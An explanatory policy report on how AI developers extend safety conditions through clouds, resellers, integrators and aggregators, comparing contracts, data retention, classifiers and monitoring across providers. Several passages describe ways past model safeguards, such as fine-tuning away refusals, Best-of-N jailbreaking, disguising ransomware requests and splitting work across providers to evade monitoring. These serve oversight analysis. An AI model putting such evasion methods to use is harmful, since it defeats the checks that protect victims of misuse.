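# Authorized Distribution Channels as a Control Point for Deployed AI Models

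## What is an authorized channel for an AI model?

An authorized channel is a route to an AI model through a firm that the model's developer has approved to host the model, resell access to it or build it into a product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells access directly and through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and has approved other firms to resell access to the models Amazon hosts. A customer who buys through one of these companies may never deal with Anthropic. Such a customer is a downstream party, meaning anyone who receives a model, or access to it, from someone other than the developer.

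Developers also attach safety conditions to their models, which govern who may use them, for what purposes, with what safeguards and records, and whether anyone may alter them. Approving sellers is one way to extend those conditions to users the developer doesn't deal with directly. How far the conditions reach depends first on who runs the model and who can see what its users type.

### From the nurse's question to the model

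A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Running a model to produce an answer is called inference. For the largest models, inference requires expensive specialised computers, so most users never hold the weights. Instead, their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model that someone else runs.

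Training an existing model further on new examples changes its weights and produces a fine-tune. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it writes new ones in the same style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusal to help with something dangerous. Anyone who holds the weights can do either without permission, while a customer who reaches the model through an API can do only the fine-tuning that the operator offers.

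Suppose a hospital gives its staff a chatbot for looking up drug doses. It bought the chatbot from an integrator, a firm that builds other companies' models into its own products. When a nurse types a question, the integrator's software puts it into a template that includes an instruction to answer only questions about medicines. The software then sends the whole text through an API to Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hosts models from many developers. AWS's computers run Claude on the text and return an answer, which the integrator's software shows to the nurse.

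The integrator bought its Bedrock access from a reseller, which sends the invoices and answers support calls, but the nurse's question need not pass through the reseller's computers. Chen's *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* announced that AWS partners could resell Bedrock, with a footnote that resale of Anthropic's models was subject to certain limitations. Opti9, one of the resellers, says it passed a separate qualification process that Anthropic runs. Resellers can also buy through a distributor. One distributor, Westcon-Comstor, reports in *Bringing Anthropic’s Claude to the channel through AWS* that it has signed its own agreement with Anthropic and that its partners can now offer the models. The hospital, the integrator, the reseller, the distributor and AWS may thus all stand between the nurse and the company that trained the model.

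### The routes compared

The hospital's chain is one of several arrangements. The table sets out the common ones in their simplest form.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who runs inference | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the customer | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud-hosted model | Developer, and the cloud where it runs the model | Cloud or developer, depending on the service | Whoever runs inference, within the retention terms | Cloud; the developer if it asks | Cloud or developer |
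| Reseller that only bills | As for the cloud-hosted model | As for the cloud-hosted model | As for the cloud-hosted model; not the reseller | Reseller best, then the cloud | Reseller, cloud or developer |
| Aggregator (many developers' models through one account) | Developer or host behind the aggregator | Developer or host behind the aggregator | Aggregator in transit, then whoever runs inference | Aggregator | Aggregator for one customer; host or developer for the aggregator |
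| Integrator | Developer or cloud | Developer or cloud | Integrator, then whoever runs inference | Integrator | Integrator for one user; the firms above it for the whole product |
| Installation on the customer's site | Developer, with a protected copy on the customer's premises | The customer's site, on the developer's software | Customer | Developer knows the organisation; the organisation knows its staff | Customer; the developer while the machine stays connected |
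| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware | Whoever runs inference | Perhaps nobody | Nobody, once a copy is out |

The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that runs it. AWS customers can buy Claude through two services, both billed by AWS. When AWS (2026) launched the Claude Platform on AWS in May, it said that Anthropic operates the service and that customer data leaves AWS's security boundary. On Bedrock, AWS processes the data and keeps it inside that boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Microsoft's customers can choose between "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic operates the service in both cases and only the machines differ, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The legal seller can be a different company from the one that bills the customer or runs the model.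 AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of Claude on Bedrock, but AWS as the seller of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, when a customer uses Claude Fable 5 or its successors, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the text. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model on the same service, AWS retains nothing. So whether anyone may inspect the nurse's question depends on which Claude model the integrator picked.

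Routes can also be combined. In a testimonial on Anthropic's *Claude on AWS*, the aggregator OpenRouter describes reaching Claude through AWS. A single request therefore involves OpenRouter, then AWS for login and billing, then Anthropic for inference. By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts, except for child-abuse material and at certain endpoints that retain text to prevent abuse. It does keep metadata, such as each request's length and how long it took. The hosts behind it have their own retention policies, and customers can exclude any whose policies they dislike.

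Of the authorized channels, on-site installation comes closest to giving the weights away. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two forms in which Google offers its Gemini models for a customer's own data centre. In the connected form, Google continues to manage the software, while the "air-gapped" form has no outside connection. For the connected form, Google Cloud requires a certified server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors, and the customer must give Google the machine's identification details when ordering. Dell, which makes the server, states that the model and the data stay encrypted from system memory to processor memory. If that protection holds, the customer cannot copy or retrain the model even though the file is in its building. But if the machine is air-gapped, Google cannot monitor its use live or shut the model off remotely.

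Open-weight models lack even that protection. Anyone can download the weights, change them and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, finds no method that gives reliable assurance against tampering. Open-weight models also trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This limits which capabilities any channel for closed models can keep out of reach.

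### What makes a firm a control point

A control point is a place where someone can both see a breach of a condition and act on it. Many firms in a chain can do only one of these. The hospital's reseller can cancel an account but sees little beyond the bill. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend a Bedrock customer who breaks its rules, but it does not receive the prompts that would show the breach. AWS can do both where it retains the text. The integrator can too if it keeps logs, though it would lose a paying customer by acting on them.

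Detecting a breach can also require knowing who sent the prompt. A question about the lethal dose of a heart drug is routine from a cardiac ward but alarming from an anonymous account. The integrator knows that the question came from a hospital, whereas AWS may know only that it came from the integrator. Unless a cloud provider or developer receives an identifier for the individual user, it would have to cut off the integrator's whole product to stop that user, and every ward that depends on the product would lose access.

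In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of a control point, describing how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware and never come into contact with the company. The argument is sound for this case, in which the developer and its closest cloud partner could watch the accounts themselves. Watching accounts through a distributor, a reseller and an integrator is much harder.

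### The conditions a developer may want to impose

Safety conditions fall into six groups, and a given channel may be able to enforce some of them and not others.

- Permitted users. A developer may restrict a model to certain customers, professions or countries. On Microsoft's service Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos models only in "limited availability", while Claude Fable carries no such label.
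- Permitted uses. Developers set these out in acceptable use policies. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared those of 30 developers and found bans on kinds of content, such as malware and fraud, alongside bans on kinds of activity: AI21 Labs, for instance, did not let customers post machine-written text automatically where more than 100 people might see it.
- Safeguards in force. These include the refusals that a developer trains into the model and the filters that someone runs around it. The second kind works only if the firm running the model, or the product built on it, keeps the filters switched on.
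- Records. Someone has to keep logs for long enough that an investigator can use them. Anthropic recommends that its customers on Microsoft's service log at least 30 days of activity. That is advice; the retention that AWS applies to Claude Fable is a condition, since a customer who refuses it cannot use the model.
- Limits on modification. A developer may forbid fine-tuning, or allow it only on its own machines after checking the training data.
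- Withdrawal. The developer may want to take back a model, or one of its abilities, that turns out to be dangerous after release.

Developers' custom contracts with clouds and other distributors often restrict use, Klyman noted, but outsiders could not tell how far those contracts changed the developer's published policy. Outsiders had little information even about direct customers, because in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

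### Staged release and structured access

The idea of controlling a model through how it is released dates from 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters, for fear that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news or automated abuse. It released the others in steps over nine months, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Four research institutions got early access through a secure interface, a non-commercial legal agreement, or both. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this "staged release" and acknowledges that it was limited because motivated outsiders could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already published, as some students had done.

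A year later, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and sold access through an API. It limited access to approved customers and uses, and reviewed every application before it went live (OpenAI, 2020). As part of the review, OpenAI asked who the application's end users would be. It cut off applications with too few guardrails against misuse by those users, which was already a safety condition aimed at downstream parties.

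Toby Shevlane named this arrangement and gave a theory of it in *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. It requires controls on modification and reproduction as well as on use, because a user who can alter the model can remove the controls on use. Selectively withholding information does not achieve the same thing. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either could not generate text or found substitute code online and had the full working model. Shevlane answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access.

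In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman thought that vetting people who download a model creates a barrier, but an unreliable one. Recipients share passwords, screens and sometimes the weights. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it in hosted form.

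*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 paper, observes that all these proposals concern decisions a developer makes about its own interface. Shevlane did allow for outside firms building applications on a model, but the developer would still run the API and monitor what came through it. On a service like Bedrock, another company owns the interface, and the developer has to get that company to enforce the developer's conditions.

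### Commercial and safety reasons for approving sellers

Companies in many trades approve their dealers mostly to hold a price, protect a brand and make sure that buyers get competent support, rather than for safety. AI developers have the same motives. OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API in 2020. The first was revenue, the second was that most organisations could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and only the third was about misuse. Chen presented the resale of Bedrock largely as a way to simplify procurement and billing while letting AWS's partners keep their customer relationships.

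Some restrictions that look like safety conditions are plainly commercial. Alibaba restricted the use of one of its Qwen models by companies with more than 100 million users, a threshold that covers large rivals but has little to do with danger. Other restrictions serve both commercial and safety purposes. In its terms for Bedrock, Anthropic bars unapproved resale in the same clause that bars customers from building a competing product. A ban on resale protects revenue and limits the number of unknown buyers. An identity check likewise guards against both unpaid bills and dangerous customers.

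A developer's motive for approving sellers determines what it looks for in them. A firm chosen for its sales force and technical staff has shown that it can find customers and keep them happy, but not that it would turn any away. Each time it does, the reseller, the cloud provider and the developer all lose revenue. Whether an approval scheme improves safety therefore depends on whether a seller can lose its approval for selling to a buyer it had reason to refuse, and not just for late payment or poor support.

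## What must resellers, clouds and integrators agree to?

When AWS opened Bedrock to resale in October 2025, Chen listed eleven developers whose models AWS's partners could sell, and only Anthropic's name carried an asterisk. The exception exists because Anthropic bans unapproved resale, both in its *Commercial Terms of Service* for direct customers and in the terms for Bedrock. A firm that wants to sell Claude on Bedrock therefore needs both a place in one of AWS's resale programmes and Anthropic's authorization.

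AWS's announcement and the customer terms from Anthropic and AWS do not state the conditions of that authorization. Westcon-Comstor has signed a reseller contract, and Opti9 had to pass a qualification process. But an outsider cannot tell from these documents whether an authorized reseller must verify its buyers, keep records about them, turn any of them away or report misuse.

### The Claude Partner Network

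The closest public document is Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*. It governs a programme for firms that promote Claude or help clients adopt it. Anthropic may give these firms funding, business opportunities and the use of its trademarks. Firms apply through an online portal, and Anthropic accepts or refuses them at its sole discretion and decides their tier.

Membership in Anthropic's partner programme does not give a firm the right to use or resell Claude. The firm needs an ordinary customer agreement for its own use and Anthropic's express approval for resale. The title "Anthropic Partner" means only that the firm belongs to the programme. A hospital that sees this title on a consultancy's website can infer that Anthropic accepted the consultancy's application, but not that the consultancy may resell Claude.

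Partners promise to follow Anthropic's Usage Policy, its policy on supported regions, and the applicable sanctions and export rules, and they are also responsible for their staff and affiliates. The most detailed duties concern bribery. A partner must go through Anthropic's anti-bribery checks, recertify its compliance when Anthropic asks, and disclose any government official who owns part of the business. The agreement contains no comparable procedure for checking the partner's customers, although Anthropic may ask for information about them. The focus on bribery is understandable in a programme whose members help to sell a product, since bribing a purchasing official is a familiar legal risk in sales, but it does little to keep out dangerous customers.

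The reporting duties also protect Anthropic and its partner programme more than they guard against misuse of Claude. A partner must notify Anthropic in writing within 72 hours of learning of a confirmed security incident that affects Anthropic's confidential information, which covers non-public information about its technology, products, customers and business plans. The theft of an unreleased product plan would trigger this duty, but a client's use of Claude to write phishing emails would not, because it exposes no confidential information. Partners must also report a compromised programme account, action against them under sanctions or export controls, and any investigation, complaint or lawsuit against them that relates to the programme.

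No clause in the agreement requires a partner to report a customer's misuse of the model. A consultancy that discovers the phishing emails could keep or drop the client without telling Anthropic. Anthropic may have added a reporting duty in its Partner Program Guide, which it makes available through the partner portal, or in the special terms for particular tiers and projects. Both override the main agreement where they conflict with it.

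Anthropic can also inspect a partner's records to check compliance, during the agreement and for a year afterwards. It must give reasonable notice and pay for the inspection. Since partners promise to follow the Usage Policy in their programme activities, an audit could in principle look into misuse. But partners must keep books, records and accounts relating to the agreement, and this duty does not require them to log what their clients type, so an auditor might find no record of misuse such as phishing emails.

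For an ordinary breach, Anthropic must give the partner ten business days' notice, during which the partner can fix the problem. Anthropic can end the agreement immediately if the partner breaks the Usage Policy in a way that Anthropic reasonably judges to create a safety, security or other material risk. This power covers the partner's own breaches, so if a partner's customer breaks the policy, Anthropic would probably have to rely on the broader ground that the partner's participation in the programme creates a material security or reputational risk.

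An expelled firm must stop calling itself a partner and return or stop using Anthropic's materials. Its customer agreement continues, so it can keep using Claude until Anthropic suspends that access separately.

The financial penalty for carelessly breaching the Usage Policy may also be small if the breach harms only Anthropic. The agreement limits each side's total liability to $50,000 and excludes lost profits. The cap does not apply to fraud, wilful misconduct, a partner's breach of confidentiality, or indemnities, which are promises to defend the other side against third-party claims and to pay what a court awards. If a partner carelessly helped a fraudster to use Claude and Anthropic spent $400,000 on investigating, Anthropic could recover at most $50,000. If the fraudster's victims sued Anthropic over the partner's project, however, the partner would have to cover the whole award, except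 for any part that Anthropic's own conduct had caused.

### How a rule reaches the customer's customers

A developer can apply a rule to people it never meets by contracting with each of them or by requiring each buyer to impose the rule on the next. A contract term that requires buyers to pass a rule on in this way is called a flow-down clause.

According to AWS, anyone who uses Claude on Bedrock agrees to Anthropic's own terms. An integrator that bought its access through a distributor and a reseller is therefore still bound directly to Anthropic, and neither middleman can weaken those terms. The reseller contract is not public, but the main restrictions on use do not depend on it.

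The direct contract is only between Anthropic and its customer, in this case the integrator. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer's users may use Claude only in line with the Usage Policy and the policy on supported regions. The integrator agrees to this on their behalf, while the hospital and its nurses make no promises to Anthropic. The Commercial Terms themselves don't require the integrator to copy the Usage Policy into its contract with the hospital. The only thing they expressly require it to pass on is a warning that the model's factual statements may be wrong and need checking.

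An integrator still has good reasons to write the same bans into its own contracts. Anthropic may suspend all or part of the integrator's access if it reasonably believes that any one of the integrator's users is breaking the rules. Anthropic must normally give the integrator 30 days to fix a breach before terminating the contract, but it can suspend access sooner and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. The integrator must also indemnify Anthropic if a third party sues over a user's forbidden use. The integrator's liability for other losses is capped at the fees it paid in the previous twelve months, which for a large customer may be far more than the $50,000 cap on a partner's liability.

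Like partners, customers must answer Anthropic's questions but generally don't have to volunteer what they know. They must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service, and must report a compromised account. The Commercial Terms contain no general duty to report a user who breaks the Usage Policy. Anthropic does not receive the prompts on Bedrock, so it may not know there is anything to ask about.

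Other models come with different terms, even within one cloud. AI21 Labs, like Anthropic, sells its models on Bedrock under its own licence. AWS itself sells Qwen, and the additional terms are the licences that accompany the downloadable weights. A customer who switches from Claude to Qwen on Bedrock is therefore no longer bound by Anthropic's rules on resale, region and use, though AWS's service terms still apply.

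The clouds also differ in how much one company must trust another. Because Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's cloud, it can apply its rules to the traffic there without waiting for Microsoft to act. Google both develops Gemini and provides the cloud, so it writes the rules and operates the machines without needing a contract with another company. In an on-site installation, however, Google knows which machine runs Gemini, but the customer decides who may use it.

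### Rules about regions and owners

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest usage policy update, announced on 8 October, concerns who may use Claude and would take effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic bars the use of Claude in regions it does not support. It also bars any organisation that is headquartered or legally registered in such a region, or that people or companies there control or majority-own. Anthropic called the update a clarification of its existing policy.

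Location is the easiest of these tests to apply, because a seller can look at a billing address or the internet address from which requests come. Ownership is harder. A software company in Singapore might have local staff and a local bank account but be 60% owned by a parent company in an unsupported region. It would pass every routine check. To find the problem, the reseller would need the company's ownership records, along with those of any intermediate companies through which the parent held its shares.

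Control is even harder to determine, because someone can control a company without owning most of its shares. In its partner agreement, Anthropic defines control, for a different purpose, as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, by contract or otherwise. If the regional rule uses the same definition, a 30% shareholder with the right to appoint the chief executive might have control.

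The people best placed to make these checks are often the furthest from Anthropic. Partners must tell Anthropic within 30 days if they come under new ownership, and Anthropic can then end the agreement, but this doesn't show who owns the partners' clients. Integrators have more to check, because the regional policy also covers their users. On a strict reading, a firm that sells a Claude-based writing tool to 5,000 small businesses would have to know who owns each of them. Few firms that sell cheap monthly subscriptions are likely to investigate this, and Anthropic would struggle to tell which of them had.

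### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models to get the company's review and approval first. OpenAI's examples, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), are model routers and AI gateways, which pass each customer's requests to another company's model. An aggregator such as OpenRouter therefore needs approval. An application that uses a model to power its own features, such as the hospital's drug chatbot, does not need approval for that reason alone, though it must still follow the rest of the policy.

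OpenAI also used prior approval in 2020, when it reviewed each application built on GPT-3. According to the policy's changelog, in October 2022 it began letting developers launch without waiting for a decision, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. The 2026 rule brings approval back for intermediaries. There are presumably far fewer intermediaries than applications, and each may serve a very large number of users, so reviewing one firm can affect many more people than reviewing one application.

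The line between an application and an intermediary may be hard to draw. A coding tool that adds its own instructions, searches a customer's files and tests the result is plainly an application. A chat website that lets users pick a model and forwards their words almost unaltered could claim to be one too. OpenAI relies on the word "directly" without defining it, so an intermediary that expects to be refused has a reason to add a few features and call itself an application.

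The policy requires approval but does not include the duties that follow, which OpenAI described in an announcement of 21 October. According to EconoTimes, approved providers must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and align their enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, interprets aligned enforcement to mean that a user banned from one service should not be able to continue on another. A duty to investigate customers goes further than anything in Anthropic's partner agreement.

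The commentary also describes an identifier, SafetyID, that an intermediary can attach to its requests. With it, OpenAI can tell apart the users who share the intermediary's account without learning their names, and can block one abuser without cutting off the rest. But a banned user could open an account with another service and get a new identifier, unless the two services compared something more stable, such as a verified name or a payment card. Huxiu notes that OpenAI has given no details of how its enforcement decisions will work.

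Some aggregators could meet these duties much more easily than others. Huxiu considers OpenRouter the best placed to win approval. It offers more than 300 models at the model makers' own prices, charges a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, and reportedly serves over five million developers. But OpenRouter does not store prompts by default. To investigate suspected misuse, it would have to store them by default for OpenAI's models, rely on records of when and how much a customer used those models, or ask OpenAI for the text.

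b.ai, an aggregator that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun announced in May 2026, is in a much worse position. By early July it had more than two million users, drawn partly by blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. This seems right, because a service that does not know who its users are cannot stop a banned user from returning.

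The same commentary argues that OpenAI has commercial reasons to license intermediaries instead of shutting them out. Intermediaries bring in customers OpenAI cannot easily reach, take on part of the cost of policing those customers, and may warn OpenAI of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Approval could also protect large aggregators from smaller competitors. The author admits that parts of this are speculation, but the point about cost matters for safety, because an intermediary that pays for its own investigations has a reason to do as few as OpenAI will accept.

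OpenAI sometimes lets a partner do things that the policy otherwise prohibits. Such an exception may apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a reseller could not pass a government client's exemption on to its next customer. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply. A cloud provider that had already negotiated a contract to distribute OpenAI's models may therefore have quite different duties from a router that applied in November.

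### One ban followed down the chain

Suppose a software firm buys access to Claude on Bedrock through an authorized reseller and uses it to run a coding assistant, which it sells to small businesses. An employee of one of these businesses uses the assistant to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Developers' policies commonly ban malicious software. The table traces such a ban from the developer to this employee.

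| Party | To whom it owes compliance | What it could notice | Remedy against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Anthropic, under the contract between the two companies | The prompts, if it retains them, but perhaps not who typed them | Whatever that contract provides |
| Reseller | AWS, under its resale programme; Anthropic, under its authorization | Unusual spending, or a complaint that reaches it | Probably loss of the right to resell; the contract is not public |
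| Software firm | Anthropic and AWS directly; the reseller, for payment at least | The prompts and the account behind them, if it keeps logs | Suspension by Anthropic; an indemnity if a victim sues Anthropic; damages up to a year's fees for other losses |
| End user | The software firm, through the employer's subscription | Knows what the program is for | The software firm can close the account; Anthropic has no contract with the user |

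Claude may refuse the request, in which case the contracts aren't needed to stop it. If the employee disguises the ransomware as a backup tool and Claude complies, the software firm has the best chance of noticing. It can see that the same account asked for file encryption on Monday, a way to delete backups on Tuesday and a payment message on Wednesday. The reseller sees only a slight rise in the firm's monthly bill, and will probably welcome the extra revenue.

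If the software firm notices, it can close the account that day. Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not require the firm to tell Anthropic, AWS or the police, and the employee can subscribe to a competitor the same day. If the assistant ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's new duties on intermediaries would not change this, because a coding assistant is an application and needs no approval.

If AWS notices first, it may be able to trace the prompts only as far as the software firm's account. AWS or Anthropic would then have to ask the firm which user was responsible. Anthropic's terms require the firm to cooperate with reasonable requests, and Anthropic can suspend the firm if it doesn't answer, but that would also cut off every other business that uses the assistant. These contracts do not settle whether a court would let Anthropic enforce its rules directly against the employee.

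The ransomware may instead be discovered only after it has locked a victim's files. If the victim sues Anthropic, the software firm must pay for Anthropic's defence and any award, with no upper limit. That gives an established company a strong reason to keep logs and read them. A start-up with three employees and little money may ignore the same risk because it couldn't pay such a claim anyway, and Anthropic would then have to bear the cost.

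## Which safeguards survive when someone else runs the model?

A contract can penalise misuse only after someone notices it. Technical safeguards can block a dangerous request as it arrives, or preserve evidence for a later investigation. Apart from refusals trained into the model, these safeguards exist only if the company running the model provides them.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show how much safety can depend on software that runs alongside the model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as lacking Fable's safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. An operator that switched off Fable's classifiers would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

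### What each safeguard needs

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they work the same way on Amazon's computers as on Anthropic's, and nobody has to switch them on. Fine-tuning can remove them, however, and users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompting technique that defeats a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak.

Filters, mainly classifiers, are a second barrier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they would also block slightly disguised attacks. When Fable's safeguards catch a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. AWS applies the same fallback on Bedrock. Filters need an operator willing to run them alongside the model and update them as users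 find ways past them.

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resends a forbidden request with small changes, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A filter that judges each request separately might block 297 of them without linking them to one attacker, whereas a monitor that compares requests would detect one account repeating the same forbidden question.

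This kind of monitoring requires the operator to link requests to a user, which is hard when thousands of people share an integrator's account. Relays, unauthorized services that forward requests through accounts they control, deliberately hide their users. Honest integrators can give Anthropic information about their end customers, without including any prompts, through the "user profiles" feature listed in its *API and data retention*.

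An investigator also needs logs, but many businesses negotiate "zero data retention", under which the operator doesn't store prompts or answers after replying. Despite the name, Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results for these customers to enforce its usage policy, and it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

To shut a model off remotely, a company must control the machines that run it or a connection those machines need. A company that runs the model on its own servers already controls the machines.

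| Safeguard | What it needs | Service that Anthropic operates | Bedrock | Integrator's product | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Unaltered weights | Present | Present | Present | Present until someone trains them away |
| Filters | An operator to run and update them | Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic's classifiers on Fable; customers can add AWS's own filters | Those of the underlying service, plus any that the integrator adds | Only those that the person running the model wants |
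| Account monitoring | Requests linked to a user | Anthropic, by customer account | AWS, by customer account | Integrator, by individual user | Perhaps nobody |
| Logs | Stored text or classifier results | Anthropic, normally 30 days for Fable | AWS, normally up to 30 days for Fable | Whatever the integrator keeps | Whatever the person running the model keeps |
| Remote shut-off | Control of the machines or their connection | Anthropic | AWS | Integrator for one user; the operator for the whole product | Nobody |

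### Thirty days of prompts on another company's cloud

Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models since it launched them in June. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. The list of models has since grown to include Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. Anthropic argues that it can detect large operations, such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion, only by looking across many requests.

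At first the rule conflicted with a promise many Bedrock customers relied on. With earlier Claude models, prompts had stayed within AWS. To use Fable 5, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", and Anthropic also required human review. AWS warned near the end of its launch post that with this setting, data would leave its "data and security boundary". Its shorter product announcement, published the same day, described Bedrock as a service that keeps customers' data within AWS infrastructure.

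Customers objected within days. Chris Farris, a researcher at the cloud security firm Securosis, argued that companies had valued Bedrock as neutral ground between themselves and the model makers. He wrote that without that neutrality, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described the practical problems. Anthropic had become another company handling customers' data, so regulated firms had to amend contracts and reconsider their legal basis for each use. Hospitals need a particular agreement under US health privacy law before they share patient records, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic would sign one for Bedrock. European firms worried that US authorities could demand the stored text. AWS had also given security teams no advance notice, and changes to the data-sharing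 setting appeared in a separate log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might miss them.

Some of these complaints came from anonymous Reddit commenters, but large customers objected too. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule prompted companies including Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models.

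AWS then took over the storage and review. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that by 2 September the required setting was "aws_review", which keeps the text with AWS. The older setting still exists, but it no longer lets AWS share content with any model's developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, software analyses all the Fable traffic that AWS retains, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. This avoids storing innocent prompts, but investigators can't go back to a request that seemed harmless when it arrived.

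Anthropic's retention condition still applied on Bedrock, but responsibility for detecting misuse passed to AWS. AWS can compare requests across the accounts it hosts, but it can't compare them with the same person's requests on Google Cloud or Anthropic's own service. If an attacker divides the work among all three providers, each sees only part of the pattern. AWS's retention rules don't cover whether AWS warns Anthropic about a suspicious account.

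### When the customer reviews its own alerts

In September Anthropic offered a further compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. A customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send alerts directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's staff need not see the text.

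Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention until the new system is ready for them. The real-time classifiers and Anthropic's other enforcement systems still apply to their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. OpenAI announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August, according to Willing.

A system that sends alerts to the organisation using the model works well for a bank when an employee misuses the model or a criminal steals a password. The bank is the victim, wants to know about the misuse, and can identify the person behind the account. The system works much less well when the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the culprit. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which organisations are eligible.

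Integrators are a harder case. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend zero retention to their own eligible business customers, under terms it agrees with the integrator. If an integrator received an alert about one of those customers, the safeguard would depend on the integrator's willingness to act against a paying client, even though Anthropic owned the detection software.

### Google's three sets of monitoring rules

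Google Cloud monitors customers differently depending on which model they use. For most of its own models, Google uses automated classifiers to detect suspicious activity. If they detect any, Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days, and its employees may read them. Customers that signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than accepting the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default.

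Google applies a stricter rule to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), currently the only model in its "Frontier" category. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, whether or not a classifier has flagged them, and analyse them automatically. Customers with a Master Agreement remain exempt from human review by default.

Google's strictest rule covers other developers' "Advanced AI", which includes every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos and several of OpenAI's GPT models. Google logs every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Google and the model's developer both run automated tools on the logs, and Google's employees may assess what the tools flag. Customers are exempt only if the developer approves. Recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models fall under the rule only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, so whether their use is monitored this way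 depends on what Anthropic has allowed each customer to do.

Google automatically exempts its large customers from human review when they use its own cyber model, but not when they use Anthropic's. This suggests that an outside developer can get a cloud provider to monitor customers more closely than the provider would for its own model, at least when the provider wants the developer's model badly enough.

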